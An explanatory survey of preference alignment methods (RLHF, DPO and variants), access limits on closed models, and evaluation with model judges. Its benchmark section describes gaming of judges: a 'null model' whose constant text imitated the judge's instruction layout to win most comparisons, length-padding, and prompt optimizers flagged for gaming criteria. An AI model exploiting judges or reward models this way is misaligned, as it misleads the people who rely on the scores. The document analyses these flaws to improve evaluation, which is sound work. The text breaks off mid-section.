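# Aligning language models with human preferences across model families, sizes and closed systems

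## Preference alignment and the access it needs

Preference alignment makes a language model favour the answers people prefer over others it could write. The model is first trained on an enormous amount of text and can imitate nearly all of it, including the careless parts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

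Developers usually align a model with human preferences by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A method that works on one model may do little, or do harm, on a model of another size or from another developer. Many of the most capable models are also closed, so users can send a prompt and get text back but can't read or change the weights. How much of preference alignment is still possible under these limits depends on exactly what it computes, so the mathematics, which is short, comes first.

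### From comparisons to rewards

Preference alignment uses preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a label for the preferred one. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a customer asks how to review a product. The chosen answer points the customer to the account dashboard and explains which button to click. The rejected one reads "Yo, just leave some quick stars or whatever, it's chill!" Developers like this format because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

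Public collections of such comparisons are large. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists WebGPT with 20,000 comparisons, HH-RLHF with 170,000 conversations in which a person marked the better of two replies, and SHP with 385,000 preferences over answers that people wrote. Other collections use a strong model as the labeller, as UltraFeedback does with GPT-4. Gao and colleagues call data "off-policy" when the model being trained did not produce the answers. These datasets are entirely off-policy for almost anyone who downloads them, which raises the question from the start of whether the preferences transfer to the model being trained.

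To get from comparisons to something a computer can maximize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind (chess's Elo ratings are the same idea on another scale). Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

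$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal scores, each is preferred with probability 50%. The higher-scoring answer is preferred with probability 73% if the gap is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change these probabilities, which is useful below.

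Giving each answer a single score is a strong assumption. It rules out circular preferences, so OpenAI tells its customers to keep their labels consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C). It also means that two groups with opposite tastes share one compromise score.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers typically take a copy of the language model, add one layer that outputs a single number, and train it to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher number than the rejected answer $y_l$, by minimizing

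$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first train the raw model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, collect human labels of which answer is better, and fit a reward model to those labels. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

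### The distribution that training aims at

That last stage does not maximize reward alone. Writing $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for the kind of answers it learned from, and without the penalty the new model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

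This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
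| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 2.154, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. C has the highest reward, but B is now the most likely answer because the reference model gave C such a low probability. A smaller β weakens the reference model's influence, so at β = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. At β = 10 they are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, close to the reference probabilities. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only redistributes probability among answers the model might already have written.

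The proof that this is the optimum takes two lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put that back into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big].$$

The first term is constant, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. In the example, the optimum scores log 2.154 ≈ 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.50, and always giving answer C scores −0.30, because the penalty for moving that far (log 10 ≈ 2.30) is more than the reward of 2.

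*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same algebra as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds a distinction between two divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty measures divergence from the reference model, while training minimizes divergence from the target $\pi^*$. This interpretation is useful here because it separates the target from the procedure for reaching it, and the formula for the target does not involve gradients or weights.

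However, computing the target directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and there are too many to enumerate. Every method therefore approximates the same reweighted distribution. PPO does so by adjusting the model's weights through trial and error. Methods for closed models shift next-word probabilities, draw several answers and keep one, have a second model rewrite the answer, or change the prompt. Some of these approximations are much looser than others. For example, it is hard to say what value of β a reworded prompt corresponds to.

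Sampling is the clearest example of how the target can be reached without access to the model's weights. If we draw a thousand answers in the example above, about 600 will be A, 300 B and 100 C. We then pick one of the thousand at random, with each B 2.72 times as likely to be picked as each A, and each C 7.39 times as likely. The pick is A 28% of the time, B 38% and C 34%. This procedure needs only a reward model and many samples. *Agentic Monte Carlo* starts from the same equivalence for agents whose weights are inaccessible, with the agent's whole sequence of steps in place of a single answer.

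### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. It does this by running the formula backwards. If the optimal model is the reference model reweighted by reward, then the reward must be recoverable from the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on differences between rewards. In the example, the log ratios for A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below its reward, so the gaps of 1 between them are unchanged.

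Rafailov and colleagues put these log ratios into the reward-model loss in place of the rewards, which yields a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. Training uses a fixed set of pairs, without sampling or reinforcement learning. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. DPO beat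 PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Researchers have since proposed many modified versions of the loss.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but this does not guarantee the same result. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model in the ratios; DPO never measures how far the new model has drifted. DPO's derivation also assumes that the reference model produced the answers in the data, which is usually untrue of a downloaded dataset. To address this, Rafailov and colleagues first train on the preferred answers alone and use the resulting model as the reference. OpenAI recommends the same order to its customers, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* suggests one or two passes over the preferred answers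 before the preference step.

The providers' advice on β is less uniform. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 and suggests starting around 1, although the sample job in its guide uses 0.1. AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* uses 0.1 as the starting value and allows 0.001 to 0.5. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* recommends 0.01 to 0.5. A setting copied from one platform to another is therefore a guess, even when both call the method DPO. The Google guide also notes that lower values mean more aggressive updates, but that a value of exactly 0 stops the model from learning. Both effects follow from the loss. As β shrinks, the optimum moves towards pure reward, but at β = 0 the expression inside σ is zero for every pair, so the loss is log 2 regardless of the weights and the gradient is zero.

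### Three claims under one name

People who publish alignment methods like to call them "model-agnostic", and the word covers three quite different claims.

Sometimes "model-agnostic" means that the training recipe works on many models, as it does for DPO. The DPO loss uses only probabilities, so anyone can apply it to any language model they can train. They must repeat the training for each model, and they can only find out whether the gain is as large by measuring it.

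Elsewhere it means that a trained component works on many models. A reward model that reads finished text can score answers from any source, so its owner can train it once and reuse it. But a component may still have requirements. For instance, a small guide model that adjusts next-word probabilities must divide text into the same units as the model it steers, or have a way to translate between the two.

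The claim that an alignment method works with any model can mean that the method only needs to send prompts and read answers. Such a method will run on any model with a chat interface, but it may or may not improve the answers of models its developers never tried.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Showing that DPO improves ten open models does not help someone who cannot train the model they use, and a prompt that can be given to any model may have been tested on only two.

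### What users can reach

Access comes at three levels. With the weights, a user can compute everything in the formulas above and train with any of the losses.

With token-probability access, the user can see or shift the model's probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities ("logprobs"), and adding them up over an answer gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Some also accept a logit bias, a number that the user adds to a chosen token's score. A bias of $b$ multiplies that token's probability by $e^b$ before renormalizing, which is the optimum formula applied to a single token, with $b$ in place of reward/β. A fixed bias is crude because it applies at every position in the answer,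 whatever the context.

With text-only access, the user can sample answers and nothing more.

Large providers also sell hosted tuning, which falls between the first level and closed access. The customer uploads preference pairs, the provider trains the model, and the customer can then use the tuned model but never sees its weights. The provider can also block the tuned model. OpenAI, for example, tests each one in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many examples in any category fail.

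OpenAI is now closing this service. The dates below come from its current retirement schedule and from an earlier version, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | What ends |
| --- | --- |
| May 7, 2026 | New tuning jobs for organizations that had never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and some older models |
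| January 6, 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their tuned versions |

A tuned model is available only as long as its base model. A customer who runs DPO on GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have eight days to use the tuned model, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which the company says is possible in some cases. OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months' notice. It suggests replacing all four models with gpt-6-luna, a GPT-6 model that customers will have no self-serve way to tune.

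Retiring a model also affects users who never tuned it. GPT-5, whose first version dates from August 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026. A prompt optimized for GPT-5, or a rewriting model built around GPT-5's behavior, must then work on its successor or be discarded. Users of closed models face this transfer problem each time a model is retired, and they have to solve it by the shutdown date.

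The other large providers still offer preference tuning. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Foundry, its cloud platform, and *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025) announced DPO there for the whole GPT-4.1 family. Microsoft also gives customers more time than OpenAI does. Under the schedule it published in February (Microsoft, 2026), tuned GPT-4o models keep running until March 31, 2027, and tuned GPT-4.1 models keep running for a year after training on GPT-4.1 ends. Customers had to sign up for tuning by March 31, 2026 to get these dates.

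Google's preference tuning also uses DPO, according to the forum announcement *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, and the sample code in Google Cloud's current instructions tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. The service handles only text and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Amazon offers DPO on three Nova models (Micro, Lite and Pro), either through an adapter or on all of the weights. The data requirements are modest, with AWS recommending at least 1,000 pairs and Google Cloud describing a typical dataset as hundreds to thousands.

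Token probabilities are becoming harder to get. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to understand the model's choices. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether their absence was a bug, and was told that models in the 3.X series no longer return them, by design. Google's customers can therefore tune a Gemini 3 model but cannot read the probabilities it assigns, so the higher of the three levels of access do not always include the lower ones.

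At OpenAI, access to log probabilities depends mainly on whether the model reasons, that is, works through a hidden chain of thought before it answers. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user dates the loss of log probabilities to o1-preview, the first such model. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." These are users' reports, and the behaviour has varied somewhat between versions. OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 also reject logit biases. The developer who opened the first thread had been reading log probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI will withdraw both models on January 14. If the rule for reasoning models also holds for the GPT-6 line, OpenAI's customers will lose preference tuning and most of their token-probability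 access within about a week of each other, and will have little beyond the models' text to work with.

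## How gains are measured

A user who can only send prompts and read answers can test whether a method has improved a model. The user sends the same prompts to the model with and without the method, shows each pair of answers to a judge in random order, and counts how often the judge prefers the new answer. The judge can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so most researchers use another language model. The reported gain therefore depends partly on the choice of judge.

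### Win rates and Elo scores

The win rate over $N$ prompts is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new answer to prompt $i$, 0 if it prefers the old one, and ½ for a tie. Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. A method that changes nothing scores 50%.

Public benchmarks usually compare a model's answers, before and after alignment, with stored answers from a fixed baseline model. The gain is the difference between the two win rates. This puts results from different laboratories on one scale. However, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeArena* that such comparisons need not be transitive, so an aligned model can have a higher win rate against the baseline than the original model did and still lose to the original in a direct comparison.

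Elo ratings turn win rates into points:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, report that DPO put a model with 4 billion parameters 176 points above its supervised fine-tuned version. The DPO model should therefore win $1/(1 + 10^{-176/400})$, or about 73%, of comparisons between the two. The best and worst DPO settings they tried at that size were 295 points apart, so the best should beat the worst 84.5% of the time. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 35 points.

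### Sampling error

Suppose a method wins 55% of comparisons on 805 prompts, which is the size of the AlpacaEval benchmark. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{805}} \approx 0.0175,$$

and going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points. So the method probably does help, but the gain could be anything from 11 to 59 Elo points. With only 80 prompts the interval would be ±10.9 points, and the same 55% could easily be luck. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

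Many researchers get the interval by bootstrapping instead. They redraw the prompts at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the score, doing this about a thousand times. Either way, the interval covers only the variation due to which prompts were in the test. It leaves out variation between training runs, and if the judge has a consistent bias, adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the biased score.

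### The main benchmarks

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* names MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena as the standard tests of the period when language models became chatbots. Arena-Hard followed in 2024, and alignment papers still use all four.

| Test | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | The same GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled win rate |
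| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Style-controlled win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, with follow-up turns | None | GPT-4 | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | Another anonymous model | The visitor | Elo score |

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 of the demanding ones. The judge model writes its own solution before it rates each pair of responses on a five-point scale, and it sees every pair in both orders.

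Arena-Hard's developers wanted hard prompts because easy ones don't separate good models. They measured this by separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. Yet MT-Bench's ranking of those models correlated at 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's. A high correlation of this kind, which benchmark developers like to advertise, is therefore weak evidence that a test can detect a modest gain in a single model.

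### Length

Model judges tend to prefer long answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on AlpacaEval's human-labelled data, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 68% of the time and Llama 3 70B chose it 78% of the time. People chose it 64% of the time, so some of the preference is legitimate, but it is very easy to exploit.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easy this is by telling six models to "Answer with as much detail as possible." In the table below, the first two columns of numbers and the last column come from their results, and the others are calculated.

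| Model | Usual win rate | When asked for detail | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gain in Elo | Gain in points after length control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 64.3 | 14.3 | 29% | 102 | 1.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 8.7 | 55% | 96 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 23.2 | 7.4 | 47% | 83 | 3.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 24.6 | 6.3 | 34% | 65 | −0.5 |
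| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 39% | 64 | 2.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 12% | 20 | 0.9 |

By raw win rate, this one sentence is an alignment method that needs only text access and transfers to six models from four developers.

Dubois and colleagues' remedy is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and then remove the part due to length. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the regression is

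$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The θ terms represent the two models' general quality. The φ term is the effect of the length difference, and the tanh flattens it so that a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose the quality terms come to 0.2, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate is then σ(0.2 + 0.76), or 72%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(0.2), or 55%.

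The length correction works fairly well. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for brief or detailed answers, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%, and raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Claude 2.1 kept 5.0 of the 8.7 points it gained when asked for detail. Its detailed answers may really have been better, or the correction may have been incomplete, and the benchmark provides no way to tell which.

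*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval's regression can estimate the effect of length only for a model that writes both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether a model does. A method that lengthens every answer could easily leave a model with no short ones.

Arena-Hard's style control extends the idea to formatting by including headers, bold text and lists as variables in the regression. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its uncorrected score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7.

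### Position, familiar style and empty answers

The order of the answers also affects a model's judgments. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo often favours whichever answer comes first, while Llama 3 70B tends to favour the last. Showing each pair in both orders largely cancels this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

A judge model's bias towards writing like its own is harder to remove. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did, and Claude models lower. Averaging its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reduced the bias and brought the ranking closer to the human one. The AlpacaEval leaderboard carries a warning that its scores may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. This is a serious problem for preference alignment, because GPT-4 also supplied the labels in UltraFeedback. A model that trains on UltraFeedback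 and then scores well on AlpacaEval 2 has learned to match GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from people's.

In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues exposed a serious weakness in these benchmarks with a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge failed to identify which words were the answer.

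| Test | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control further inflated the null model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adding almost ten points to the raw 76.9% because the text was short. Zheng and colleagues also tried two defences, rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text, but neither was enough.

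In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, the lead author, posting on GitHub as xszheng2020 (2024), asked the benchmark's maintainers to list the result. They listed it with the word "adversarial" in its name and published the text so that others could recognize it. The null model is clearly not a useful assistant, but a program that searches for high-scoring prompts or answers could find a subtler version of the same trick without anyone intending it.

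### How well judges agree with people

JudgeArena is open-source software that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with any judge the user chooses. Its default judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a win probability, $\sigma(0.3\,(s_B - s_A))$. Scores of 9 and 7 give the higher-scoring answer a 65% chance of being better, and scores of 10 and 1 give it a 94% chance.

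Lushtaku and colleagues measured how well seven judge models agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. If the judge and the voters each picked either side half the time, a kappa of 0.17 would mean they agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs. Lushtaku and colleagues did little better themselves when they relabelled 200 prompts by hand, reaching only 0.2, since people often disagree about which of two good answers is better.

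Many of these disagreements average out. When one of the better judges, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, replaced the human voters in 2,000 comparisons among 20 models, the Elo scores were off by 54 points on average. This is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a gap of 54 points corresponds to a win rate of 58%, as large as many of the gains alignment papers report. Comparing a model with a modified version of itself may be more reliable, since some of the judge's errors should affect both versions equally, though they may not if the method changes the style of the answers.

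Agreement also varies by language. Lushtaku and colleagues could not rule out that the judges' agreement was due to chance in three of the languages they tested, so the software excludes those languages by default.

### Which tests are still informative in 2026

OpenAI scheduled both GPT-4 models used in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 for shutdown on March 26, 2026, and a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* confirms that the judge is gone. The baseline answers are saved, so new answers can still be compared with them, but only by a different judge, whose scores are not comparable with the old leaderboards. Arena-Hard v2.0 will have a similar problem when OpenAI withdraws its default judge, GPT-4.1, in January. An open judge avoids this because its users can keep a copy. In Lushtaku and colleagues' tests, the open model Gemma 4 31B tied for the best agreement with people and was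 also the cheapest judge, at $0.25 per thousand verdicts.

The old baselines have also become easy to beat. With Gemma as the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wins 78% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1. On Arena-Hard v2.0 it wins 50%, which leaves room to measure a gain or a loss. The seven weaker models in the same comparison win at most 15% on v2.0, so the older tests are still better for models like these. MT-Bench is now the least useful of these tests. It has few questions, its best grades were close to the maximum two years ago, and it did not cleanly separate the sizes of Qwen3.5, while AlpacaEval and both versions of Arena-Hard did.

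Chatbot Arena still has fresh prompts and human voters. According to Gostev's talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), it tracks roughly 700 text models. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some developers tested several variants of a model and published only the best, and simulations suggest that choosing among ten can add about 100 points. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that runs the site, thanked its critics and said it planned improvements. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that about a thousand fraudulent votes could shift a ranking if the site had no defences against bots. For someone testing a new prompt or rewriting model, the main obstacle is that a new entry needs weeks or months to collect enough votes.

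### What a claim of transfer requires

Evidence that an alignment method transfers between model families has to come from target models whose families played no part in training the method or choosing its settings. If a method developed on Llama 3 8B raises the win rate of every model tested, but all of those are Llama models, the result shows only that the method works at other sizes. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) carefully tests an automatic prompt-improvement method, but GPT-4o generates all of the answers, so the results are good evidence about GPT-4o and very little evidence about other models.

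The judge must be independent of the training signal. If a method selects answers with a reward model, that reward model's scores will go up almost automatically, even after the answers have stopped improving for people. Using judges from two developers is a simple precaution. Mahadik and colleagues used Qwen and Gemma, whose rankings agreed closely for all but the smallest model. The test prompts must also be independent of the training signal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that training on a mixture with 70% Chatbot Arena data raised a model's Arena-Hard score by 112%. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, so much of that gain may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

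A fair comparison also accounts for the computation used per answer. A method that drafts sixteen answers and returns one uses about sixteen times as much computation as the model answering once, and almost any sensible use of that extra computation would help somewhat. The fair baseline is therefore the original model with sixteen drafts and a simple rule for choosing among them. AlpacaEval's leaderboard did not require this baseline, and it listed Samba-CoE-v0.2-best-of-16 next to ordinary chat models. Singhal and colleagues were stricter, giving TextGrad, their closest competitor, the same number of rounds of improvement as their own method.

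Researchers should also repeat the whole procedure several times with different random seeds. Singhal and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of ten runs on their reasoning tasks. If a method's scores over ten runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points above the average, so a team that publishes only its best run overstates the method's average performance by that amount.

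A higher win rate can hide a loss elsewhere, such as worse arithmetic or a tendency to ignore formatting instructions. Mahadik and colleagues therefore ran seven tests with fixed scoring alongside the chat benchmarks, including GSM8K for mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. Prompt optimizers must also be checked for gaming the criteria. A separate judge flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's for this.

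Tests for lost capability work only if they can still detect a difference. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classifies nearly half of 60 benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. That share depends heavily on the paper's choice to calculate error as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$, which is meant to stop huge benchmarks from dominating. With this adjustment, a 10,000-question test on which the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88% counts as highly saturated, although the ordinary formula would easily separate the two scores. The paper's ranking of benchmarks by saturation depends less on this choice.

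The report should give gains in both points and relative percentages, along with the starting score. A 112% gain is 5.6 points from a starting score of 5 and 28 points from 25. The request for more detail helped Claude 2.1 nearly twice as much as GPT-4 Turbo in relative terms, but much less in points. In Elo, the two gains were almost equal. Averages of relative gains across many models are especially misleading, because a weak model that improves from 2% to 4% contributes as much as one that improves from 40% to 80%.

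## Whether training methods carry over between model sizes

Small models take much less compute to train than large ones. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, one DPO run took about 32 GPU-hours on a model with 1.7 billion (1.7B) parameters and about 165 on one with 14 billion. Developers would therefore like to choose a loss and its settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether training methods carry over between model sizes. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, kept the settings fixed and compared loss functions at four sizes. Mahadik and colleagues kept the DPO loss and compared settings at five sizes. Both report that the best choice for a small model can be one of the worst for a larger one. The evidence is fairly good for settings but weaker for loss functions, because the most striking reversal depends on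 how the test answers are marked.

### How IPO, KTO and SimPO change the DPO loss

DPO's loss depends on the gap $h_w - h_l$ between the log ratios (new model to reference model) of the preferred and rejected answers. Widening this gap always lowers the loss, so training can widen it indefinitely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes how DPO can overfit when people nearly always prefer the same answer, because the reference model then stops constraining the new model. Preferences always appear unanimous in a dataset with only one label per pair.

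Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5. Training should raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the loss goes up again if the odds rise further. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can hit this target and still favor the rejected answer, because the target is relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one, a model that hits the target exactly still makes the rejected answer about seven times as likely.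 Ratios this large are common between whole answers, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It learns from single answers with a label of good or bad, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. With default weights, the loss for one answer is

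$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(h - z)\big)\ \text{if good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - h)\big)\ \text{if bad}.$$

Here $z$ is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the new model and the reference model. Raising the probability of good answers indiscriminately also raises $z$, so the loss does not change. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so an answer whose $h$ is far from $z$ has almost no effect on KTO's updates. DPO, by contrast, makes its largest updates on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. KTO is therefore less sensitive to wrong labels, but it may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

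Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) scores an answer by its average log probability per token:

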